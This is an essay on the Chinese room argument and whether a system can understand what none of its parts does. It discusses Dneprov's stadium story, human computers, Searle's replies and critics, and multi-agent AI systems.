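# The Chinese Room and Whether a System Can Understand What None of Its Parts Understands

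## Systems whose parts do not know the task

An old question in the philosophy of mind is whether a system can understand something that none of its parts understands. The human brain suggests that it can, since an English speaker understands English although no single nerve cell does. Other cases suggest that it cannot. If a crowd of people each follow simple rules for handling symbols and together produce a correct translation, it seems odd to say that anyone or anything there knows the language. The American philosopher John Searle published the best-known treatment, the Chinese room argument, in 1980. In it, one person does all the symbol handling alone. The question has since become practical, because many AI systems now consist of several models and tools that each handle part of the job.

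### The stadium

Nearly twenty years before Searle, the Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich wrote a short story about the crowd version under the pen name A. Dneprov. In *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), a Professor Zarubin gathers 1,400 young mathematicians in Lenin Stadium on a Sunday, seats them in numbered blocks and gives them rules. A typical rule tells a participant to take the binary number (a string of ones and zeros) that a neighbour calls out, add his own number to it, and pass the sum to one person or another depending on the result. The narrator cuts each number down to its first four digits and passes those on. The process lasts four hours, and when a bored and dizzy student leaves before the end, the narrator hands her numbers to the next man along.

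The next day Zarubin asks the delegates what they had been doing. One guesses an attention check, another a test of binary codes. He asks who speaks Portuguese, and they laugh, because nobody does. Then he reads out a Portuguese sentence and the Russian translation they had produced, which in English reads, "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator immediately thinks of the student from Saratov. The delegates had been imitating a Soviet computer, the Ural. The Georgians had held the program, the Ukrainians the rules of grammar and the Russians the dictionary.

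The students did not understand the sentence, since they knew neither Portuguese nor that they were translating. Zarubin is a better candidate because he wrote the program and knew what the numbers were for. But he did not carry out the translation, and a patient person with a grammar and a dictionary could write such a program without being able to read a Portuguese newspaper. So if anything understood the sentence, it was the stadium as a whole.

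Dneprov has a student called Golovin argue the case for the whole system. Golovin says that the delegates acted as switches or neurons, and that although nobody believes a single neuron has thoughts, many neurons together produce a thought. Zarubin replies that in that case "machine superthoughts" must have filled the air over the field, unknown to the people producing them. Golovin sits down, and Zarubin announces that machines cannot think. But Zarubin has made the idea sound silly without showing what is wrong with it, and the same jibe would work against a brain, whose cells are unaware of the thoughts they help to produce. Golovin has not proved much either, because nerve cells can jointly produce thoughts without every large arrangement with a correct output doing so. Whatever the system in the stadium understood of the sentence, it did not detect that the last word was nonsense.

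### Paper machines and human computers

The British mathematician Alan Turing had already described a program that a person carries out by hand, which he called a paper machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote in 1948 of having made one that played chess. The person following its plain English instructions did not need to know chess, or even that it was a game. A string such as "N–QB7" could be a meaningless mark to that person and a knight move to the opponent. The students in Dneprov's stadium might have been ignorant only because each saw so little of the work, but the person who runs the paper machine carries out every step and may still not know what the steps accomplish.

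Such arrangements have existed. People worked as "computers" long before the word meant a machine, and Turing wrote instructions for human computers in the wartime effort to break German codes. In New York, a relief programme for the unemployed set up the Mathematical Tables Project in 1938. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) credits the project's mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, with breaking complex calculations into basic steps that people with only elementary skills could perform side by side. At its height the project employed some 450 people, according to *Prehistory*, a history page from the US standards institute, NIST. Most of them only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two divided.

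These workers did not understand negative numbers, so the planners gave them black and red pencils and put the rules on a wall sign: black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and any sheet with a mixed pair goes to Group 2. A worker could therefore handle negative numbers correctly without knowing what they were. The project later did calculations for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and the workers did not know what the calculations were for.

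Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, divided some of its computing in the same way. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls testing a program for IBM punched-card machines before the machines had arrived. He and his colleagues filled a room with women at desk calculators. One added, another multiplied, and another only cubed the number on an index card and sent the card on. The group worked much faster than when each person did every step, and it matched the speed predicted for the IBM machines.

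Once the machines came, young soldiers with some engineering talent operated them, punching in numbers that nobody had explained. They finished three problems in nine months. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, then got permission from the security staff for Feynman to tell them what the work was for, and the group finished nine problems in the next three months. The soldiers also began to invent improvements. When a deck of fifty cards contained a mistake, for example, they would rerun about ten cards around the error while the full deck kept moving. Other changes make the two periods hard to compare, since Feynman had just taken over from a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and the group was also running two or three problems at a time. Still, the uninformed soldiers had produced correct answers, if slowly, and by Feynman's account they found better methods and clever repairs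 only after they learned what the numbers meant.

Lack of information is also different from lack of ability. Geoffrey Chew, later a well-known theoretical physicist, worked at Los Alamos as the personal human computer of the mathematician John von Neumann. He punched the keys and drew the curves, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (2017) records that he did not understand the purpose of von Neumann's equations.

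The worry behind all these cases goes back at least to 1714, when the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something simple and without parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Mind* interprets him as reasoning that whatever perceives has to be truly one, a single "I", which a collection of parts can never be. Unlike the parts of Leibniz's machine, the 1,400 parts in Dneprov's version are people, so Zarubin could ask them what they had understood and get answers.

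### The terms

A component is a part of a system that takes inputs and gives outputs. It may be a person, a program, a model or a tool. A component is a black box if the observer or the other components have access to its inputs and outputs but not to its workings.

Syntax covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics covers what the symbols mean. "Red plus red makes red" is a rule of syntax. It is a fact of semantics that the two colors, red and black, stand for positive and negative numbers, and the adders in New York could do their work without knowing this.

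Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. Many newcomers misunderstand the word because it covers much more than intending to act. An intention, in the ordinary sense used here, is a state that commits an agent to a course of action and guides what it does. A desire for chocolate has intentionality because it is about chocolate, but someone on a diet may have that desire all afternoon without ever intending to eat any.

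Functionalism is the view that a mental state, such as a pain or a belief, is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to a doorstop, which is a doorstop because of what it does. If functionalism is right, an arrangement of telephones and clerks could in principle have a mind. This is why critics of the view built examples out of people. In the most famous, from Ned Block in 1978, the population of China stands in for the cells of a brain.

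### A present-day case

A compound AI system combines several models, tools and memory stores to work on a task. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues introduced the term in 2024 in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, first published on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. They contrasted such systems with a single model, which is a statistical program, such as one that predicts the next piece of a text. One of their examples was Google's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests constructions for a geometry problem and a separate program uses formal logic to work out what follows from them. Others have since adopted the term, including Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, who use it in the same sense in *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*.

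*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, describes a system of this kind. Suppose a user asks for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. One model, the lead agent, makes a plan and saves it to a memory store so that the plan isn't lost when the system cuts off working text beyond a certain length. It then writes task descriptions for several other models, the subagents. Each subagent searches the web with its own tools and its own working text, and sends back what it found. The lead agent combines the results, orders more searches if needed, and passes the finished report to another model that attaches the sources. On this request the system found the right answers, while a single model searching step by step did not.

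The system partly resembles the stadium. Each subagent is a language model that could translate Zarubin's sentence unaided, but it has only part of the overall job. In that respect it is more like Geoffrey Chew at his calculator than like a student adding binary numbers. The search tool and the memory store are more like the student. Any judgment about whether the whole system understands therefore has to account for components of very unequal ability.

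### Two kinds of opacity

People who call such systems opaque may mean that an observer cannot see how a component works, or that a component does not know its role in the whole. Either can easily be true without the other. Zarubin could have followed every number across the field, rule by rule, yet the students did not know what task they were carrying out. A hired translator knows exactly what the letter is for, but her client has no idea how she gets from the Portuguese to the Russian.

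Anthropic ran into both problems. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the developers could not see why. A poor search query, a bad choice of sources or a failing tool would have looked the same from outside. The developers fixed this by recording each step the agents took, although such a record does not show what happened inside the model. The other problem arose among the subagents. When they were given only a short instruction to research "the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The subagents could not coordinate, and better records for the developers would not have changed that. The remedy was a fuller task description, with a clear objective and boundaries.

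Designers can also hide the workings of a system's components from one another. In a customer-service example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent reads a customer's full order history and the main agent receives only a summary of a few dozen words (50 to 100 tokens). If the summary leaves out a refund, the main agent has no sign that there was one.

Someone judging whether a system understands should treat the two kinds of opacity differently. When an observer cannot see into a component, the judge lacks evidence that better instruments may supply. When a component does not know its role, that is a fact about the system, and it would remain true even if the observer could see everything. The stadium and paper machine examples depend entirely on this second kind of opacity.

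### Three claims

The question "Does it understand?" can be about any of at least three claims. The first is that the whole system has functional understanding, which is defined by what a system can do with information and how it does it, regardless of experience. The second is that the whole system intends something. The third is that it has conscious understanding, which includes an experience of grasping the meaning.

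The same system can get different answers on functional understanding, intention and conscious understanding. Suppose the chess-playing paper machine uses a rule to score every legal move in the current position, plays the best one, and starts afresh at the next turn. It gets out of check, takes undefended pieces and copes with positions its author never considered, so it arguably has some functional understanding of chess. It probably lacks intention, because nothing carries over between moves that would commit it to, say, an attack on the king's side. An opponent who sees such a plan is reading it into the moves. The scoring rule gives the machine a standing preference among moves, which could be called an aim of winning, but that is not a commitment to a course of action. Whether there is any conscious understanding remains open, because the person following the instructions has experiences,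 though none of chess, and the quality of the play does not show whether anything else in the room has any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility of a robot that has the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog but doesn't understand human language. Evidence that a system has consciousness, desires or beliefs is therefore not interchangeable with evidence that it understands language.

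Searle's argument is the natural place to start, because it makes the case against understanding with a single person and a rule book. A judge can then ask whether a part's ignorance shows anything about the whole and, if the whole might understand, which entity would be doing the understanding. Correct answers will not settle that, so the judge has to look at how the system produces them, and then at how its symbols come to be about anything in the world. Consciousness needs separate treatment after that. Intention is easiest to study in groups of people, such as committees and companies, which sometimes seem to hold views or aims that no member holds. Information that several components carry jointly and none carries alone can also be measured. The judge can use all of this to assess a compound AI system one claim at a time.

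## Searle's Chinese room argument

Searle aimed his argument at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. Some people in the field believed that the machines literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replied by imagining himself doing the computer's job.

### Schank's story programs

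One of the Yale programs was SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism. A script, in Schank's sense, is a stored sequence of the events that normally make up a familiar situation. The restaurant script consists of arriving, sitting down, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. People who tell a story about a restaurant leave out most of these events, and SAM uses the script to fill them in.

*What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) gives the example of a story in which a hostess seats John and hands him a menu, he orders lobster, the service is quick, and he leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions eating or a bill, yet SAM printed "Lobster" when asked what John ate, "John" when asked who paid the bill, and "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed the lobster.

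SAM matched each sentence to an event in the script and filled in the events between, producing a causal chain in which each action led to a state that made the next action possible. For "why" questions it also had a small tree of goals. Eating was at the top. The next level held going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving, and the level below that held minor acts such as getting a menu. To explain a minor act, SAM looked for the next goal on the level above, so it answered that the hostess gave John a menu in order for him to order. Paying comes after eating, so it had no higher goal to explain it. SAM therefore used the next goal on the same level and answered that John paid so that he could leave.

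Searle gives two short stories about a man who orders a hamburger. In one, it arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. In the other, he is very pleased with it and tips well. Neither story states whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader can tell. SAM could also answer such questions. In an example from the teaching notes *Understanding Connected Text*, it answered that John did not eat his burnt hamburger "because the hamburger was overdone", and that he left without paying because he was angry. The notes also record a famous blunder by FRUMP, another script program, which processed a headline about the Pope's death shaking the western hemisphere and reported an earthquake.

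According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank explained in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in each story. SAM did have this modest, functional kind of understanding. Searle was attacking strong AI, his name for the bolder view that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Applied to the Yale programs, strong AI implies that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. Searle did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

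Searle added in a note that he was not attributing strong AI to Schank himself. He did attribute it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI research, who had written that their computers had exactly the same kind of cognition as humans. Schank later grew more skeptical, and by 2015 he held that no computer understands what people tell it.

### The room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with more English rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes, and isn't even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. The people outside have names for all of these things, but he does not know the names.

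| What the operator handles | What the people outside call it | Counterpart in SAM |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of symbols | A script | The stored restaurant script |
| Second batch | A story | The text about John and the lobster |
| Third batch | Questions | "What did John eat?" |
| Symbols he hands back | Answers | "Lobster" |
| Rules in English | The program | SAM's instructions for matching events and finding answers |

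The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that no reader outside could tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The English stories serve as a control. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands the hamburger story only in English. The difference between understanding and not understanding therefore cannot lie in the quality of the answers.

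In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) retold the story for readers of *Scientific American* without the three batches. The room now contains baskets of symbols and a rule book. Someone outside may ask, in Chinese, for the operator's favorite color, and he may return a sentence naming blue without knowing that the question was about color. This version involves open conversation, which was far beyond SAM, though Searle had insisted from the start that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs. As late as 2001, Robert Damper, a critic of the argument, dismissed a program that could converse so well as science fiction. Language models now hold such conversations in Chinese, so that objection no longer applies.

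### The argument in three lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the argument roughly as follows, with Searle as the "I":

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The first premise covers anything that runs the program because strong AI treats the material as irrelevant. If only the program matters, a man following it from a rule book must understand Chinese just as a machine running it would, and a single exception refutes the view. The second premise comes from the thought experiment, and Searle finds it obvious. Some critics object that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. But his ignorance is not only a lack of awareness, since he also could not translate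 one of his own answers into English or find the hamburger on a Chinese menu.

The argument is weaker against strong AI's second claim, that the program explains human understanding. If the program can run without understanding, it cannot be the full explanation, but people might still understand English partly by running a program. Searle admits that he has not disproved this empirical possibility, but says nobody has given any reason to believe it.

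### From the operator to the room

Searle finds that he understands nothing and concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks. This inference works only if the operator corresponds to the whole computer. But in the 1990 version, Searle calls himself the computer, the rule book the program, and the baskets the database. A machine needs all three to answer questions, so by these labels the operator is only one component. His not understanding Chinese doesn't by itself show that nothing in the room understands it.

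The first premise has the same problem. "Anything that runs the program" could refer to the part that carries out each instruction or to the entire machine with its memory. Schank was no clearer, attributing understanding to the computer in the title of his 1978 paper and to the program in the text. If strong AI is only the claim that the whole system comes to understand, an operator who doesn't understand is not a counterexample. Searle then needs another premise: if the operator doesn't understand, nothing there does.

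Applying the argument to a distributed system requires the extra premise that if no component understands, the whole does not understand either. In Dneprov's stadium, no student could even assert the second line of the argument, because each ran only a fragment of the program. The step from components to whole seems small in Searle's room because one person does all the active work there. It seems much larger in the stadium, where a student adds binary numbers and the whole system translates a sentence.

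According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese even if the operator does not. Searle answered by imagining that the operator memorizes the rules. He had heard this reply when he presented the argument to AI researchers, who also proposed putting the computer in a robot or having it simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, and objected that people judge one another's minds by behavior too.

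The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 27 commentaries with Searle's paper, though he later gave the number as 26. One commentator, Douglas Hofstadter, called the paper a "religious diatribe against AI, masquerading as a serious scientific argument" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). By 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes was defining cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

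### Degrees of understanding

Critics also told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, and that whether someone understands is sometimes a matter for decision. Searle agreed, saying that he understood stories in English, to a lesser degree in French, and to a still lesser degree in German. But he held that his argument needs only clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence. He understood no Chinese at all, and his car and his adding machine understood nothing: "they are not in that line of business." When people say that an automatic door knows when to open, Searle takes them to be using a metaphor, which comes naturally because tools serve human purposes. He says that the computer has no understanding in the literal sense, not even the partial kind he has of German.

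This answer is convincing about the operator, who understands no Chinese at all. It settles less about the room as a whole. Searle cannot count the room as a clear case of not understanding, because whether it understands any Chinese is the point in dispute.

SAM is harder to classify than the car. It could infer that a character ate a meal the story didn't mention, but Lehnert reports that recognizing unusual events and building a causal chain around them were problems "far from resolved". By the standard of functional understanding, SAM ranks slightly above an adding machine and well below a person who has eaten in a restaurant. Searle would reply that SAM "understands" only in the sense in which the door "knows". The disagreement is then about which kind of understanding is in question, and his remark about clear cases does not settle that.

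### The derivation from axioms

From 1984 on, Searle also presented a more general argument, with no room in it. The 1990 version has three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

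Searle's first axiom is that a program's rules make no reference to meaning. For example, a rule in Turing's early theory of computers might be to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The second axiom is that thoughts have intentionality, which means they are about something. The third is that handling symbols neither constitutes meaning nor guarantees it.

The third axiom is the controversial one, and Searle defends it in two ways. He says that at one level it is true by definition. He also says that the Chinese room demonstrated it, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as the usual reading. If the axiom is true by definition, it establishes that shapes are not meanings but leaves open whether a physical machine that handles shapes in the right way also has states with meaning. TheSecond defense makes the axiom depend on the Chinese room, and therefore on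 the inference that the whole room doesn't understand because the operator doesn't.

The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's derivation by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to treat following the recipe as if it were the recipe itself. A recipe is only text, but baking is a physical process involving flour and heat, and a running program is likewise a physical process in a machine.

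Searle argued in 1980 that the same program can run on computers, water pipes or English speakers, so whatever else a particular machine can do belongs to the machine and not to the program. This counts against the claim that the program alone is enough for understanding, but it does not show that any particular machine lacks understanding. A functionalist can also reply that all these machines share a pattern of causes and effects when they run the program, and that this pattern produces a mind.

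### Brains and other machines

Searle denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He thought that machines can obviously think, because human beings are machines and they think. In 1980 he allowed that Martians might have minds although their brains were made of different stuff. In 1990 he said the same of silicon chips and vacuum tubes, and he called the prospect of artificial thinking systems "up for grabs". He also granted that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that brains think and fit some description of a computer. Searle died on September 17, 2025 (Kuhn, *John Searle (1932-2025)*, 2025). Semafor's report of his death at 93, *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025), described the Chinese room as an argument that AI could never be conscious, a common summary that goes further than Searle did.

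Searle's own view was that brains produce minds through their particular biology. His example was thirst, in which a substance called angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and makes nerve cells there fire, which causes the feeling. A computer could simulate every step, but Searle argued that this would no more produce thirst than simulating a stomach would digest a pizza. He therefore added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. It follows, he argued, that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains, and that brains cannot cause minds solely by running a program.

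Searle's requirement that a machine have causal powers "at least equal" to a brain's is a weak one. He compares it to saying that an electric engine, whatever its mechanism, needs as much power as a gasoline engine to drive a car as fast. But engineers can measure an engine's power, and Searle names no corresponding quantity for brains, so nobody could use his conclusion to check whether a given machine has the required powers. The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that these powers lie in patterns of connection that carry out the right information processing, which a computer might have. Searle's comparison with digestion doesn't rule this out, because although a simulated stomach can't digest a pizza, a simulated calculator does give the right sum. Searle would say that it is a sum only to the people who read it, so the question is again whether the machine's symbols mean anything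 to the machine.

### Understanding and consciousness

The main argument of the 1980 paper concerns understanding and intentionality. In his response to the commentaries, Searle distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of a mind from the kind that exists only for an observer. The Chinese answers are about hamburgers to the people who read them outside, but nothing in the operator's mind gives them that meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality, and in 1992 he wrote that the mind consists of qualia, meaning subjective experiences, "right down to the ground". By 2010 he was saying that the Chinese room demonstrates that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

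According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this shift. The room cannot be an example of a program running without consciousness, because the operator is conscious the whole time he is seeing the symbols and reading the rules. At most, it shows that the program gives him no new experience of understanding Chinese. Whether the program produces such an experience anywhere else again depends on whether what is true of the operator is also true of the whole system.

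The Chinese room also doesn't show that understanding requires consciousness. The man in the room is conscious and understands no Chinese, which shows that consciousness is not sufficient for understanding it. To show that consciousness is necessary, Searle would need a case in which something has everything else that understanding requires but fails to understand because it has no experience. His view that the two are connected is a separate thesis about the mind. Someone who rejects it can agree with him that no program is sufficient for understanding and still think that a machine with the right causal powers could understand Chinese without experiencing anything.

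## Whether a part's ignorance shows that the whole does not understand

According to the systems reply, Searle is right that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but the whole system understands the stories. That system includes the man, the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. The reply is an objection to another premise Searle needs, that nothing in the room understands Chinese if the man doesn't.

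The philosopher Jack Copeland, a more cautious critic, argues only that the operator's ignorance does not rule out understanding in the system. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, he compares Searle's reasoning to the inference that a company has never sold pajamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, has never done so. That inference is invalid because the company may have sold pajamas there even if Bill has not. Copeland does not claim that the room understands Chinese, and he thinks that SAM, the story program Searle had in mind, understood nothing.

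### Copper, arithmetic and guns

Inferences from parts to wholes sometimes work. If no part of a machine contains copper, the machine contains none, because any copper in it would have to be in one of its parts. The inference fails for weight, since a truck can weigh ten tons even though none of its parts weighs one ton. A group can also have an ability that none of its members has. Braswell, in *Copeland on Searle*, imagines one person who can multiply but not add and another who can add but not multiply. Neither can work out 5 × 5 + 6 alone, but if the first passes 25 to the second, they get 31.

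The inference from parts to whole therefore fails for any property that parts can produce by working together. Understanding English is such a property, since a brain understands English although none of its nerve cells does. Searle can hardly object, because he holds that firing nerve cells cause every mental event, from thirst to thoughts about mathematical theorems. The example refutes the general principle that a whole lacks whatever its parts lack, but it does not show that the room's parts together produce understanding as a brain's do.

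Searle's defenders can say that the operator is not an ordinary part of the system. Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, imagines a lawyer whose client has shot and killed someone. The lawyer argues that the system of man and gun did the killing, and that this implies nothing about the man alone, who no longer has the gun. No jury would accept this argument. Restrepo thinks the operator uses his rule book as the killer uses his gun, or as a cook uses a recipe. He adds that Turing modeled his computing machines on a person working with fixed rules and paper, so the person in the room is the computer and the rest is "school-supplies".

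In the example of the man with the gun, facts about one component settle whether the whole is guilty. If the man is innocent because he fired in self-defense, nobody would suspect the combination of man and gun, because guilt depends on a decision and the man made it. In the Chinese room, the rule book determines which answer goes out, and the operator only carries out its instructions. If a gun chose its own targets and directed the man through a code he could not read, his state of mind would no longer settle who or what was responsible.

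Restrepo also accepts that when a population shares the computation, no one person can be the computer. His defense therefore does not cover Dneprov's stadium or any other system that divides the work. He ultimately disagrees with Searle, arguing that the man in the room does understand Chinese.

### Memorizing the room

Searle's answer to the systems reply is to get rid of everything outside the operator. As Searle tells it, the argument runs:

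1. The man memorizes the rules and all the stored symbols, does the calculations in his head, and leaves the room to work outdoors.
2. Nothing now belongs to the system that is not in him.
3. He still understands no Chinese.
4. The system therefore doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

Searle's reply that the man could memorize the rule book is better than it may look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates it to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, who has lost his memory and relies on notebooks. If Otto together with his notebooks remembers an address, he should remember it unaided once he has memorized the notebooks. By the same reasoning, if the man together with his rule book understood Chinese, he should understand it after memorizing the book. But Otto can read his notes, whereas the man can't read the Chinese symbols, so memorizing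 them teaches him their shapes and not what they mean.

Damper doubts that anyone can know what it would be like to have memorized such a program, since doing so is far beyond human ability. He recalls learning multiplication tables by rote as a child and feeling that he understood multiplication better as he used them to solve problems. But he admits that a teacher was encouraging him to understand, whereas the operator doesn't even know that he is answering questions. So it is reasonable to grant Searle the third step.

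Some of Searle's opponents replied that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the two are not remotely alike. He says the English subsystem knows what the stories are about and what the word "hamburgers" means, while the Chinese one has only rules for which meaningless shape follows which. He adds that the Chinese subsystem is really part of the English one, because the man follows its rules in English. But Searle is describing what the man knows while he applies the rules. His opponents were asking whether anything else is true of the memorized program as a whole.

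### From whole to part

In the original room, Searle argued from a part (the operator) to the whole (the room). Once the operator has memorized the rules, he is the whole and the Chinese system is a part of him, so Searle is now arguing from whole to part. Copeland points out that this argument is valid only with a further premise, which he calls the "Part-Of" principle: if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it.

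In Copeland's counterexample, a group of fanatical AI researchers kidnaps a man, wires his skull to a keyboard and a screen, and imprints a program on a small area of his brain without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and future. The man sees the formulas and proofs on the screen but can't make sense of them. A part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

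Searle might insist that the man can now prove theorems too, even if he denies it. Copeland replies that the man's denial would then not be evidence of what he can do, and neither would the operator's denial that he understands Chinese be evidence that he doesn't. Searle's whole argument depends on the operator's denial, so he can't rely on both that denial and the Part-Of principle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of Copeland's argument that doesn't involve a kidnapping. Copeland says that people can catch cricket balls because modules in their brains solve tensor equations, which handle quantities with several directions at once. Yet a fielder who catches the ball may be unable to solve such equations on paper. This example is more familiar but also easier to dispute. Someone could say that the fielder's brain only produces movements that the equations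 describe, just as a falling ball moves according to the equations of physics without solving them. The imprinted brain area avoids this objection because it prints out proofs.

Braswell adds a real case, blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's visual cortex can still respond to things they cannot consciously see. One patient walked down a hallway and avoided trash cans and filing cabinets he was not aware of. Some part of him was processing information about obstacles that he could not have reported. This is evidence that the part had a functional ability, but it leaves open whether that ability counts as understanding.

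Searle could give up the general principle and defend it only for understanding. Against this, Copeland imagines researchers who get a man's liver to work as a brain with its own connections to the outside world. Searle would have trouble rejecting this example, since he allows that any material with the right causal powers could have a mind. If the liver had those powers and had learned Chinese, a man who knew no Chinese would have a part that understood it. The memorized program may lack such powers, but the man's ignorance doesn't show that it does, so Searle would need an argument about programs.

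### The stomach

Searle has a stronger argument when he asks what reason anyone has to credit the system with understanding. The only reason he can find is that a program answers Chinese questions well enough to pass the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In his example, the English-speaking man and the Chinese system both pass, and he thinks that only the man understands. Anyone who replies that the system must understand too because it passes is assuming that passing is enough for understanding, which is one of the points in dispute.

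Searle then asks what else would count as understanding if input, output and a program in between were sufficient. He says that at some level of description the stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, and so do the heart and the liver. If that is enough for the Chinese system to have a mind, the stomach should have one too. An opponent may reply that the stomach takes in food and the room takes in information. Searle answers that the operator finds no more information in the Chinese symbols than in the food. The programmers outside treat the symbols as information, and they could treat the stomach's input and output the same way if they wished.

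Searle reasonably demands that a theory of mind separate things that have minds from things that don't. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats could be said to have beliefs. Searle considers any theory with that consequence refuted, because it could not explain what is special about minds.

The stomach does not defeat every version of the systems reply, though. To read digestion as a conversation about restaurants, someone would have to invent a new code for each meal, and all the sensible answers would come from that person. The room's answers make sense in ordinary Chinese, which existed before the room did, and they still make sense when someone asks a new question. A defender of the systems reply can use this difference to exclude the stomach. But to answer Searle's objection this way, the defender must claim more than that the system has a program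 with the right inputs and outputs. The claim must also cover what kind of program it is and how it produces its answers.

### Who begs the question

Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question because its defenders insist, without argument, that the system must understand Chinese. Copeland agrees, and says his own objection concerns only the validity of Searle's inference. Damper sees little difference between that objection and the systems reply, because if the reply is only that the understanding could reside in the whole system, it already includes Copeland's point. Damper is right about this, and the cautious version of the reply does not beg the question, because it leaves open whether the room actually understands Chinese.

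Searle is open to the same complaint if he treats it as a logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The philosopher Michael Shaffer says that both sides beg the question and offers an objection meant to avoid this. In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009), he grants every detail of Searle's story, including that the operator lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states. He disputes the step from there to the general conclusion that syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

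Shaffer's objection is modal. As he reads Searle, the step holds only if there is no possible world in which the operator fails to understand and syntax is still sufficient for meaning. Shaffer describes such a world. It has a law of nature by which meaning emerges from sufficiently rich systems of symbols, somewhat as liquidity emerges from molecules that are not liquid. It is otherwise just like our world, which may have the same law. Nothing in Searle's story rules out such a law, so Shaffer can reject the step without claiming that any actual room understands Chinese.

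Shaffer's example is awkward in one detail, because he attributes the operator's failure to a symbol system that isn't rich enough, while Searle lets supporters of strong AI choose any program they like. The example works better if the meaning emerges in the room as a whole and not in the operator, and Shaffer notes that his point applies to that case as well.

Nute published a reply to Shaffer in 2011, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Searle's definition of strong AI already provides one answer. As he described it in 1990, strong AI claims that computers with the right programs must be thinking, not just that they might be, because thinking is nothing more than running the program. In Shaffer's world the program produces meaning only with the help of an extra law, and the same program would produce none in a world without that law, so the program alone is not sufficient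 for meaning.

This defense saves Searle's conclusion by narrowing it. If he has refuted only the claim that a program would produce understanding under all possible laws of nature, a computer running the right program may still understand, because the actual world may have a law by which running that program produces understanding. Shaffer gives no evidence that such a law exists, but the operator's ignorance can't settle whether a real system understands.

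### The Chinese gym and the luminous room

In January 1990 *Scientific American* printed Searle's argument alongside a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Searle's critics thought that his argument about a man with a rule book might not apply to neural networks, which consist of many simple units that excite or inhibit one another through connections of different strengths. Searle responded by replacing the room with a gym full of English-speaking men who do the work of the units and connections. The gym gives correct answers in Chinese, although none of the men knows any Chinese. Searle adds that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

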